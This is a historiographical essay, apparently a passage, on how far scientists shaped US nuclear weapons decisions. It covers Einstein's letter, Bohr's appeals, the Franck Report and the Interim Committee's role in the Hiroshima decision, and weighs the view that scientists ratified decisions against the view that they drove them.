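# How much scientists influenced nuclear weapons decisions, according to historians

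## Which decisions, which scientists, and what influence means

Physicists and chemists have advised the United States government on nuclear weapons since 1939, six years before the first nuclear explosion. Some proposed and built the atomic bomb, and some sat on the committees that discussed its use. Over the next half-century, many argued in public about hydrogen bombs, nuclear tests and missile defences. Some historians think this advice changed what governments did, while others think scientists mostly lent their authority to choices officials had already made.

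The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), who took part in one of the campaigns he describes, concludes in *Not just Oppenheimer* that scientists have been able to change policy when the public took an interest. The historian Barton Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (1975) is less encouraging for advisers. He argues that President Harry Truman inherited from Franklin Roosevelt a set of atomic policies he "neither wished to abandon nor could easily escape". But the successes von Hippel describes come mostly from the 1960s to the 1990s, while Bernstein's article is about the Second World War. A general view of scientists' influence often depends on which decision its author has in mind.

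### The decisions in dispute

Most of the argument concerns seven decisions or groups of decisions. The earliest is the decision to start the bomb project. In August 1939, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic weapon. Roosevelt made the formal commitment in October 1941, when he approved a major research project to find out whether the United States could build a bomb, and at what cost. By then scientists had an official channel to him through Vannevar Bush, who chaired the Office of Scientific Research and Development. According to Bernstein, Bush had already told the president that such a bomb would be a thousand times more powerful than existing explosives.

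In 1945 the authority to use the bomb against Japan lay with Truman, who had become president in April. Scientists reached him indirectly through the Interim Committee, a group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that advised on atomic policy from May 1945. Its Scientific Panel had four physicists: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, submitted their own report opposing a surprise attack on Japanese cities. In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2005) considers it unsettled whether Truman made a decision at all or inherited one.

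The issue in 1946 was control of nuclear energy, at home and abroad. Congress settled the domestic question by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The younger veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, had no committee to speak for them, so they opened a small office in Washington and lobbied as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Truman took the international question to the United Nations. Oppenheimer had led the drafting of the report behind the American proposal, the Baruch Plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the Soviet Union opposed the plan because it wanted its own nuclear weapons before accepting any scheme that might leave the Americans with a monopoly.

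Truman also decided, in January 1950, to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, known in the 1940s as the Super. Von Hippel puts its power at a thousand times that of the 1945 bombs. Scientists had officially advised the Atomic Energy Commission since 1947 through the General Advisory Committee (GAC), chaired by Oppenheimer. The GAC opposed a crash programme. Edward Teller and Lawrence wanted the bomb built, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, supported them.

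Unlike the earlier decisions, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 required Soviet agreement. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev agreed to end all nuclear tests except those underground, and the US Senate had to consent. Scientists advised presidents directly through the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) from 1957 to 1973. Outside the White House, the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies had collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists against atmospheric testing.

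The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was also an agreement between governments, those of Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. The treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors. President Lyndon Johnson had decided in 1967 to deploy missile defences, although his science advisers argued against the system. Scientists then argued against missile defences at Senate hearings. They also made their case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of international meetings, begun in 1957, on the danger of nuclear war.

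The last group of decisions dates from the 1980s and 1990s. President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme, in 1983. Congress imposed a moratorium on American nuclear tests in 1992, and a comprehensive test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not come into force. PSAC no longer existed, and American scientists worked through Congress and private groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council. In Moscow, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

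In 1945, an adviser who wanted to stop the bombing of Hiroshima had to persuade the president or the few men around him. By 1970, a scientist whom the president had ignored could still appeal to the Senate, the newspapers or the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Evidence about scientists' influence in one period is therefore a poor guide to their influence in the other.

### What counts as influence

An adviser influenced a decision if it would have been different, or made at a different time, without the advice. This standard is demanding, and several things that fall short of it can be mistaken for influence.

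Suppose a mayor has decided to close an old bridge for repairs in June. An engineer asks for half an hour of her time and gets it. He now has access, the ability to put a view before the person who decides. He tells her that she is right to close the bridge, and she quotes him at the next council meeting. This is ratification, which is advice that agrees with and lends authority to a choice the official has already made or would have made anyway. The engineer then mentions that the town could run a ferry during the repairs, which nobody at the town hall had thought of. The mayor has her staff work out the cost and drops the idea. This is agenda-setting, because he brought an option to her attention that she would not otherwise have considered then. It would have become influence if she had run the ferry. Before he leaves, he shows her photographs of a cracked pier, and she moves the closure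 from June to March, so he has influenced her decision about the date.

The mayor's plan for June makes that case easy to judge. Historians of real decisions seldom have such firm evidence and must argue for a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing, such as a piece of advice, had been different. Plans and diary entries that predate the advice are one kind of evidence for such a claim. Agreement between the advice and the outcome is weak evidence, because advice that only ratifies a decision also agrees with it. The answer may also differ for one scientist and for scientists as a group. If a second engineer was waiting outside with the same photographs, the first made no difference as an individual, but the engineers as a group did.

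The Danish physicist Niels Bohr is about as clear a case of access without influence as the nuclear record offers. In 1944 he met Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to urge an approach to the Soviet Union before an arms race began. Churchill rebuffed him, but Roosevelt said he agreed, and Bohr left the White House believing that he had changed American policy. Bernstein found that Roosevelt never spoke of the proposal with interest to any associate, and that within weeks he signed an agreement with Churchill that kept the Soviet Union out and put Bohr under watch. Bernstein interprets the friendly reception as Roosevelt's habitual "genial deception".

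### Advisers, lobbyists and promoters

Scientists also tried to influence governments from both inside and outside. Herman Wolk, a historian at the US Strategic Air Command, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) that some scientists had entered politics by advising the government at its request, while others lobbied, alone or in groups, for a point of view or a piece of legislation. Advisers usually have access and secret information but must stay silent in public. Lobbyists are free to speak but may know less, and have to work through Congress, the press or public alarm.

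A third role, the promoter of a weapon, can fall on either side of Wolk's division. Promoters press the government to build a weapon it does not yet have, as Teller did with the hydrogen bomb, and they can do so from a government committee or a university. They need a separate category because most of the advisers and lobbyists whom historians write about were asking for restraint. Counting pleas for a new bomb together with pleas to forgo one would hide any difference in how governments received them.

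The labels describe people's actions better than the people themselves. Szilard was a promoter in 1939 because he feared a German bomb. In 1945 he was a dissenter inside the Manhattan Project, and in 1962 he proposed a lobby to bring scholars and scientists to Washington. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe were senior government advisers when they published their technical case against missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968.

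An early attempt to bring order to all this sorted scientists by the policy they favoured. Robert Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traced the conflict among scientists since the war and called their arrival in political life one of the great events of American history. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the three schools he found:

- The control school began with the Franck Report and wanted international agreements with effective inspection.
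- The finite containment school accepted, from the late 1940s, that the United States needed atomic bombs to contain the Soviet Union, but was reluctant to keep adding more powerful ones. The GAC's opponents of the hydrogen bomb belonged here.
- The infinite containment school, Teller and Lawrence among them, held that control would work only in a completely open world, and that the arms race would go on until the political quarrel behind it was over.

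The line between control and finite containment was never sharp. Oppenheimer told the National War College in 1947 that the control proposals were sound, but said in the same speech that conflict with the Soviet Union was destroying the basis for them. Gilpin's scheme is still useful for describing what a scientist wanted, but not for determining whether he got it or whether officials would have made the same decision without him.

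### How the archives opened

For more than a decade after the war, the public knew the 1945 decision mainly through the people who had made it. Stimson published the standard defence in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. He argued that the choice had been between the bomb and an invasion, and that the sole motive was to save American lives. *Hiroshima as Politics and History* (Sherwin, 1995) shows that this account was a deliberate response to critics. James Conant, a former chief science administrator of the Manhattan Project, had urged Stimson to write the article because he feared the effect of growing criticism. Stimson told Truman that he meant it partly for "educators and historians". Stimson's article left out an idea that appears often in his diary, that the bomb would help to restrain Stalin after the war.

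Researchers could not read Stimson's diary until 1959. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians used the commission's secret records for a volume published in 1962, but outside scholars could not. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), Gar Alperovitz drew on the diary to argue that the United States dropped the bomb mainly to impress the Soviet Union. His critics and sympathisers tested his argument against the archives. J. Samuel Walker recounts in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* that they could soon use the Manhattan Project's records and portions of the Roosevelt and Truman papers. By the mid-1970s most of them had settled on a middle position, that the United States used the bomb primarily for military reasons and secondarily for diplomatic ones.

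Four historians of this period matter most on the question of scientists' influence. Martin Sherwin (1937–2021) wrote *A World Destroyed* (1975), which used the first wartime documents that the Atomic Energy Commission released and newly opened British records. He and Kai Bird later wrote *American Prometheus*, a biography of Oppenheimer.

Bernstein, who taught at Stanford University, published mostly journal articles based on the same newly opened files. Sherwin's obituary in Passport (2022), a journal for historians of American foreign relations, credits the two men with starting the "post-revisionist" phase of the debate, in which explanations combined wartime and postwar motives instead of relying on a single one.

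Gregg Herken's *Cardinal Choices* (2000) covers the scientists who advised presidents from the atomic bomb to the Clinton years. Herken recalls in *Martin J. Sherwin* (Perspectives on History, 2021) that he wrote his dissertation under Sherwin. He became a historian and curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum.

McGeorge Bundy (1919–1996) helped Stimson write his memoirs, published in 1948, and was national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson from 1961 to 1966. According to Stanley Hoffmann in the New York Review of Books, Bundy's history *Danger and Survival* (1988) uses archives for the decisions of Roosevelt, Truman and Dwight Eisenhower, and Bundy's own experience for Kennedy's.

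Bundy's two roles make him an awkward but valuable witness. Walker notes that, forty years after Stimson's memoirs, Bundy conceded that Stimson had overstated how far the administration considered other options.

The archives helped historians study advice mainly by supplying dates. Bernstein, for example, could cite a letter from Bush to Roosevelt of July 16, 1941, and compare its date with that of the October approval. The files of two Stimson aides who helped him set up the Interim Committee, one of them Bundy's father, Harvey, are also open, and the Center for Research Libraries' *The Manhattan Project and the Development of the Atomic Bomb* describes digital copies of them. Truman's diary notes from the Potsdam Conference of July 1945, however, were not published until 1980, and many important intercepts of Japanese messages stayed secret until 1995. The National Security Archive's *80th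 Anniversary of the Atomic Bombings* (2025) added newly published records on how American and British officials first assessed the effects of the two bombs.

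## The view that scientists ratified the decision to bomb Hiroshima

Historians who think scientists only ratified nuclear policy rely mostly on Hiroshima. Sherwin and Bernstein, who made the case in the 1970s, both found that American leaders had assumed for years that they would use the atomic bomb once it was ready, and that Truman inherited this assumption along with the project. If they are right, the bombing would have gone ahead even if the four physicists of the Scientific Panel had not endorsed it in June 1945.

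Sherwin published the argument in a 1973 article and expanded it in *A World Destroyed* (1975). As Walker summarises the book, senior officials put off deciding how to use the bomb because it was still only a potential weapon, but they never seriously asked whether to use it. Sherwin thought they dropped it mainly to end the war as soon as possible, and regretted that they had not weighed the alternatives. He suggested that softer surrender terms might have made the bombing of Hiroshima unnecessary, and considered the attack on Nagasaki indefensible. Bernstein's 1975 article reaches similar conclusions about motives but focuses more on why officials considered each alternative worse.

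### The assumption of use

The men who ran the project assumed the bomb would be used, as their papers show. In October 1942 Stimson told General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day where he could. By 1944 officials were writing to each other about what would happen after they used it.

Bernstein also reports contrary evidence, mainly from one week in September 1944. In an agreement signed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Three days later Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should drop the bomb on Japan or hold a full-scale test at home and then only threaten to use it. Bush answered that the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein found no sign that the president raised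 it again with Bush or Stimson, both of whom kept careful records. The Americans misfiled their copy of the Hyde Park agreement and did not see its cautious wording until late June 1945, so it had no effect on Truman's policy.

Truman took office on April 12, 1945, knowing very little about the project. He admired Roosevelt, relied on Roosevelt's advisers, and lacked the confidence to act independently. In a later article, *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (1995), Bernstein stressed that Truman also faced a political risk, because the project might have looked like a gigantic waste if the government never dramatically demonstrated the bomb's value. Admiral William Leahy was the only close adviser who may have challenged the use of the bomb, but his opinion carried little weight because he had long insisted that it would not work.

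On April 25 Stimson and Groves briefed Truman. Both men's notes suggest that everyone in the room assumed the bomb would be used on Japan, and that they discussed the Soviet Union and postwar policy. Truman agreed to set up what became the Interim Committee. When Stimson wrote to invite its members, he did not list the question of whether to use the bomb among their responsibilities. Bernstein concludes that the bombing was "not a carefully weighed decision but the implementation of an assumption".

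Agreement from scientists could hardly have changed such a policy. The better test is what happened when scientists disagreed with some part of it.

### Bohr's appeals in 1944

Bohr was the first scientist to try to influence policy on the bomb at the highest level. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it and to propose international control. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, quoted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that none of the powers could be sure the others were sincere until they had discussed what each would concede to a system of control.

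Bohr had better connections than most scientists. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of Roosevelt's, took up his cause and spoke with the president for an hour and a half in April 1944. Frankfurter got the impression that the bomb "worried him to death", and left with permission for Bohr to tell British officials that Roosevelt was eager to explore safeguards. Churchill rebuffed Bohr in May. Frankfurter then arranged Bohr's own visit to the White House on August 26, which left Bohr very hopeful. Bohr wrote again on September 7 that the moment was favourable for approaching the Soviets. Less than two weeks later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. Roosevelt also had someone find out how Frankfurter had learned of the bomb.

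Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant what he said. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, neither leader took Bohr's views seriously. James MacGregor Burns and Margaret Gowing, the historian of the British project, thought that Roosevelt was sincere and that Bohr had persuaded him, but that Churchill talked him out of it at Hyde Park. Bernstein replies that Roosevelt did not reverse himself there. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in August 1943 not to share information about the bomb with anyone else without British consent. In June 1944, between Frankfurter's first visit and Bohr's, he signed a further agreement to bring uranium and thorium ores under joint Anglo-American control. Bernstein's argument is stronger because he can point to a consistent series of actions, while the case for sincerity rests on private conversations.

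Bohr's position as a foreigner without an official role in Washington may not fully explain his failure, because Roosevelt also overruled Bush and his deputy, James Conant, who were American officials. In 1943 Bush and Conant opposed a closer atomic partnership with Britain, partly because they feared it would make international control impossible, but Roosevelt went ahead with it.

Bohr may have had one small effect. Bush believed that when Roosevelt asked him in September about threatening Japan instead of bombing it, the president was thinking of Bohr's suggestion that the Allies threaten Germany. If Bush was right, Bohr led Roosevelt to consider an alternative to the bombing, but only during that conversation.

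### From recommendation to petition

Doubts about using the bomb were strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely finished its part of the work. According to a U.S. Army history, small groups there were questioning the bomb's use by early 1945. Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March and had Einstein ask the president to see him. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, recounts that Roosevelt died with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to reach Truman and got an appointment for May 28 with James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state and the president's representative on the Interim Committee. As Szilard remembered the meeting, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Europe.

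The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel met three days later, on May 31. The minutes cover the bomb's likely effect on Japan, relations with the Soviet Union and the kind of target to choose. Oppenheimer told the meeting to expect an explosion equal to 2,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Some of those present doubted that an atomic attack on an arsenal would differ much from current bombing raids. He answered that it would produce a column of brilliant light rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet. Over lunch, a few people, perhaps at only one table, discussed a demonstration of the bomb. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail and encourage the Japanese to fight on, or Japan might move prisoners of war into the target area.

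On June 1, without the panel present, the committee accepted Byrnes's recommendation that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning. Byrnes took the recommendation to Truman.

In *The Franck Report*, dated June 11, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any authority on national and international policy. They wrote because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They expected the first bombs to be small and inefficient, and doubted that these would break Japan's will to resist, since ordinary bombing had already burned its major cities. They were mainly concerned with what would follow the war, and they argued from two opposite assumptions.

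Franck's group argued that if an agreement to prevent nuclear war was possible, a surprise attack might destroy the chance of one, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it. The group proposed revealing the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, "before the eyes of representatives of all United Nations". The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

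The Franck Report predicted that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first bomb revealed the secret. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level, while the United States would need five or six years to build a substantial stockpile. The United States would therefore benefit from delaying the race by keeping the bomb hidden for as long as possible. This argument would have appealed even to a reader who cared nothing for Japanese civilians or international control. It also counts against the demonstration that the report is famous for proposing, because a demonstration would have started the race as surely as an attack.

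Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Stimson on June 12 with a covering memo that criticized it. He complained that the report did not mention the lives an early end to the war would save. Byers points out that it does mention saving American lives, and she suspects that Compton meant to blunt the report's effect. Compton also wrote that without a military demonstration it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required national sacrifices. He was one of the four members of the panel that would judge the report, and he told Stimson that the panel would consider the matter and report in a few days.

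The panel rejected the demonstration on June 16. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation to use the bomb without warning. One member, Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, dissented in a memorandum of June 27, in which he argued for warning Japan in advance. Bernstein notes that Bard was one of at most two members who had not known about the bomb before joining the committee, and that this left him freer to criticise what the others took for granted.

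Szilard's petition to Truman came last, on July 17, the day after the first successful test in New Mexico. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, 68 other scientists signed it. Franck's group had argued from American interests, but Szilard wanted a moral protest, and he thought it important that many of the project's scientists go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bomb at that stage of the war. The petition went through the Army, and Truman did not see it before Hiroshima.

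The order of events supports Bernstein's case. The Interim Committee recommended the bombing ten days before the date on the Franck Report and more than six weeks before the petition. The Chicago scientists do not seem to have known about the recommendation. Compton had told his senior staff that the committee existed, but apparently not that it would advise immediate use, and Franck's group wrote as though the question were open. If their report had arrived before May 31, officials would at least have had a written case for a demonstration when they discussed targets, but by June 11 the group had to persuade those officials to reverse their recommendation.

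But the order of events alone cannot prove that dissent was hopeless. On June 21 the Interim Committee reversed its position on telling the Soviet Union about the bomb, so it could reopen a question after making a recommendation. There is also little reason to think that earlier dissent would have done better, since Szilard had made his case to Byrnes before the committee reached its conclusion. The members stood by their recommendation to use the bomb mainly because they still agreed with it.

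### What the panel advised

The short *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) begins with two aims for the first use of the bomb, which were to improve international relations and to help save American lives. It then contains three pieces of advice or comment, of which historians usually quote only the second.

Their first recommendation was that, before the bombing, the United States should tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might use them in the war. It should also invite suggestions on how to cooperate, they advised.

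The panel then admitted that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use because they thought it would save lives and improve the chances of peace. The panel was closer to the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

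Those two sentences make different kinds of claims. The four physicists could speak with authority about what an explosion would look like and how far away people would see it. But whether the sight would persuade the Japanese cabinet to surrender depended on politics in Tokyo, and whether there was any other acceptable way to end the war depended on military plans they had not seen. Bernstein thinks they might have advised differently if they had known that the invasion of Japan was not due until November, or if they had waited for the July test, which was more impressive than they expected. Oppenheimer later described their work on the demonstration as "quite slight".

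The panel also judged a different proposal from the one Franck's group had made. Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, point out that the group wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for arms control. The panel considered a demonstration to Japan as a way to end the war. It could therefore reject the demonstration without answering the group's argument for it, although it did mention the worry about future negotiations.

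In their closing paragraph, the four men wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems. The disclaimer was honest, but they had already given a judgment on those problems. Their judgment supported the decision as a ratification would, because Stimson could now tell critics that the project's leading physicists had considered a demonstration and rejected it.

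The panel's advice to inform other governments is more revealing because it went against existing policy. Bush and Conant had been urging an approach to the Soviet Union since September 1944. They expected the Soviets to have a bomb within about four years, while Groves thought it would take them about twenty. On May 31 Byrnes sided with Groves, and the committee chose secrecy. On June 6 Stimson told Truman that nobody should reveal anything to Russia until the first bomb had fallen on Japan.

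The panel's report strengthened Bush and Conant's position. On June 21 the committee, including Byrnes, voted to advise Truman to tell the Soviets about the bomb before he used it, if a suitable opportunity arose. Stimson also changed his mind, and in early July he put the proposal to the president. This meets the definition of influence because a committee and a cabinet secretary dropped a policy they had endorsed weeks before, largely because of scientists' advice.

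Truman did not take the advice. At Potsdam on July 24 he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not say that it was atomic or mention international control. Bernstein offers three explanations, which could all be true. Truman may have wanted to avoid hastening Soviet entry into the war, he may have thought that the bomb would impress Stalin more without a warning, and he had no policy yet on sharing atomic information and did not want Stalin to ask. Perhaps he would have said nothing at all without the committee's advice. Still, of the panel's two recommendations, the government followed the one that agreed with its plans and abandoned most of the other.

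### The alternatives officials rejected

A defender of the scientists might say that they failed because they pressed for the wrong alternative. Bernstein considered five ways the United States might have ended the war without the bomb, or before using it, and asked why officials had turned each one down.

- **Waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war.** By April 1945 Japan had lost control of the seas and could not bring its army home from Manchuria, so American planners no longer thought a Soviet attack there essential. After the July test General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, felt that the United States could win without Soviet help. Truman did not want to ask Stalin for favours, and Byrnes hoped to finish the war before the Soviets could make gains in China.
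- **A warning or a demonstration.** John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, proposed at the White House on June 18 that the United States tell the emperor about the bomb and threaten to use it. The others found the idea attractive, but nobody could promise that the bomb would work. They feared that a failure after a warning would raise Japanese morale.
- **A promise that Japan could keep its emperor.** Joseph Grew, the undersecretary of state, had urged this since at least April. Truman was at times sympathetic, and early drafts of the Potsdam Proclamation, the Allied demand for surrender of July 26, contained such a promise. Byrnes took it out after Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, warned that it might stiffen Japanese resistance and damage the administration at home. The military chiefs also wanted it removed.
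- **Pursuing Japan's peace feelers.** American intelligence was reading the messages in which Japan's foreign minister asked his ambassador in Moscow to seek Soviet mediation. As late as July 27 the minister could not offer concrete terms. Truman and Byrnes concluded that the peace party in Tokyo would not prevail until further attacks had crushed the military's hopes.
- **Continuing with conventional war.** Admiral Ernest King believed that a naval blockade would be enough, but the army had little faith in it. Planners expected up to 30,000 American casualties in the first month of an invasion. Officials thought they could not justify any delay that might make an invasion necessary while they had an unused weapon.

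Bernstein does not defend all these judgments. He thinks the administration was probably wrong about the emperor, and Stimson conceded in 1948 that a clearer statement might have ended the war sooner. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. But Bernstein argues that each alternative looked slower or riskier at the time to men who, as he puts it, were not trying to avoid using the bomb. He rejects the charge that they turned down the alternatives to have an excuse to drop it.

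Scientists had special knowledge about only one of the five alternatives, the demonstration. The others had advocates such as the diplomat Grew and Admiral King, who outranked any physicist and could speak to the president or his military chiefs, but they also failed. This suggests that the scientists lost mainly because of what they asked for, and that more access or better arguments would probably not have changed the outcome. It also limits what Hiroshima can show about the influence of scientists in particular.

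### The committee as a way to manage dissent

The political scientist Leon Sigal extended the ratification argument in *Bureaucratic Politics & Tactical Use of Committees* (1978), arguing that the Interim Committee was used to manage dissent over the bomb as well as to provide advice. An official who faces opposition can refer the matter to a committee, which gives critics a place to send their objections and the eventual decision wider backing.

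The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes Groves as later explaining that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decisions alone and that people outside the military had taken part. The museum's historians add that the Scientific Panel was meant partly to calm discontent among the project's scientists. On May 31, its four members received permission to tell their colleagues that a committee existed and that they had complete freedom to give it their views.

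This view fits the handling of the Franck Report, which went from Chicago to Stimson's office, then to the scientific panel, and no further. It also fits the report's censorship. Manhattan Project censors inked out one sentence entirely. The Franck Report had also warned against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone", and a censor removed the reference to the tacticians.

Groves is an imperfect witness, however, because he was not a member of the committee and was speaking after the war, when he had reasons to play down civilian advice. The museum gives the Franck Report and Szilard's petition as examples of the discontent, but both came after the panel existed, so they cannot explain why Stimson created it. The unrest in Chicago earlier in the year is a better explanation. The reversal on June 21 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee existed only for show.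 Stimson seems to have wanted real advice on what would happen after the war, and cover for a decision on which he was not seeking advice. The panel's members were also sincere. Oppenheimer said later that their two overriding considerations were saving lives and the stability of the postwar world, and Conant and Teller shared the hope that using the bomb would make peace more likely. Their sincerity is compatible with Sigal's argument, which requires only that Stimson's office sent the question to people who already shared its view.

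### Replies on behalf of the scientists

Alice Kimball Smith gave a more sympathetic account in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), a history of the scientists' political movement from 1945 to 1947. She writes about the dissenters as much as the advisers, and follows them from wartime Chicago to the public campaigns after Hiroshima. Byers, who draws on Smith's book, shows how hard it was to dissent inside the project. The Army ordered younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, recalled not knowing that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions.

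The charge that scientists ratified the decision applies to the four members of the panel and to Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, who sat on the Interim Committee itself. It does not apply to the scientists Smith describes. A historian who writes that "the scientists" endorsed the bombing leaves out the seven who signed the Franck Report and the 69 who signed Szilard's petition. Their dissent shows that scientists disagreed about the bomb and that officials listened to the ones who approved, but it does not show that scientists had influence.

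Kutchesfahani (2020), an admirer of the dissenters, writes in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* that the bombings might have been prevented had the Truman administration heeded the Franck Report. That is true, but it assumes that the administration could have been persuaded to heed the report, which is the point in dispute. At the other extreme, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko call scientists' effect on American policy about the bomb after 1944 "inconsequential". A reviewer for Not Even Past, a history website, objects, citing later meetings between American and Soviet scientists. Those meetings are a good reason not to apply Craig and Radchenko's judgment to the whole Cold War, but they have no bearing on scientists' influence in the summer of 1945.

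A stronger reply is that the panel had more influence than Bernstein allows, because it closed off the option of a demonstration, which officials might otherwise have tried. If Oppenheimer and his colleagues had told Stimson that a demonstration could work, he might have had to take it seriously. Yoshida and von Hippel have worked out what a demonstration for Japan could have looked like.

One possible demonstration was a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across. The blast could have spared the shore, though not every boat. But the fireball would have been brightest after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that brightness within eight seconds. Few officials would have been looking, those who were might have been blinded, and there would have been no damage to inspect in the morning. The other possible site was a forested mountain within 50 kilometres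 of Tokyo. People in the capital would have seen the flash, and the bomb would have left burned and flattened trees over an area three kilometres wide. Yoshida and von Hippel ask whether this would have done as much to end the war as the destruction of two distant cities, and answer "possibly".

The panel was too quick to say that it could propose nothing, but a different answer seems unlikely to have changed the outcome. The people who discussed a demonstration over lunch on May 31 had rejected it more than two weeks before the panel reported, and two of their reasons, the risk of a dud and the risk to prisoners of war, did not depend on how impressive the explosion would be. McCloy's proposed warning met the same fear of failure on June 18, although a warning, unlike a demonstration, would not have used up a bomb. The United States had two bombs to drop by August 9 and did not expect a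 third to be ready until after the middle of the month. The July test weakened the argument about a dud, but officials did not reopen the question. Support from the panel might have prolonged the discussion in June, but nothing in Bernstein's evidence suggests that Stimson or Truman was looking for a reason to wait.

Scientists had much more effect on how the United States used the bomb. Groves's Target Committee included the physicist William Penney, who worked on the size of the blast and the distance at which it would kill, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who did calculations. The committee looked for cities more than three miles across that the blast could damage effectively and that the air force was unlikely to bomb before August. When it met in Oppenheimer's office on May 10 and 11, the first item on the agenda was the height of the explosion. The height affects how many buildings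 fall, because a bomb that explodes on the ground uses much of its energy digging a crater, and one that explodes too high spreads its blast too thinly. Officers without scientific training could not have worked out the right height, so the Army needed physicists, although another physicist could have replaced Penney.

Officials had the last word even on the choice of targets. Stimson removed Kyoto, one of the committee's two preferred targets, from the list. Conant, a chemist, suggested on May 31 that the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, and the Interim Committee adopted nearly the same words the next day. But the crew over Hiroshima aimed at a bridge near the centre of the city.

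## The view that scientists had most influence when they argued for weapons

The scientists who tried to prevent the bombing of Japan failed, but the bomb existed only because other scientists had persuaded the government to build it. Some historians and former advisers conclude that scientists had the most influence when they argued for weapons. Their case rests mainly on Roosevelt's commitment to the atomic bomb in 1941 and on the origin of the hydrogen bomb. Solly Zuckerman, a chief scientific adviser to British governments in the 1960s, and Herbert York, an American physicist who had run a weapons laboratory, extended the claim to the whole arms race.

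### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each split nucleus split more than one other nucleus. Szilard had thought of this in 1933 and kept it secret. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission. Joliot-Curie's team published its measurements, and by the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret project.

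Szilard, Teller and a third Hungarian-born physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to Einstein because they wanted to keep the Belgian Congo's uranium ore from Germany, and Einstein knew the queen of Belgium. The resulting letter, dated August 2, went to Roosevelt instead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein helped write and revise the letter as well as signing it. Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to Roosevelt, read it aloud to him on October 11. According to the University of Washington Information School, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up", and formed a committee.

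The Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs, moved so slowly that Einstein wrote again. Ord calls it badly run and short of resources. By early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three.

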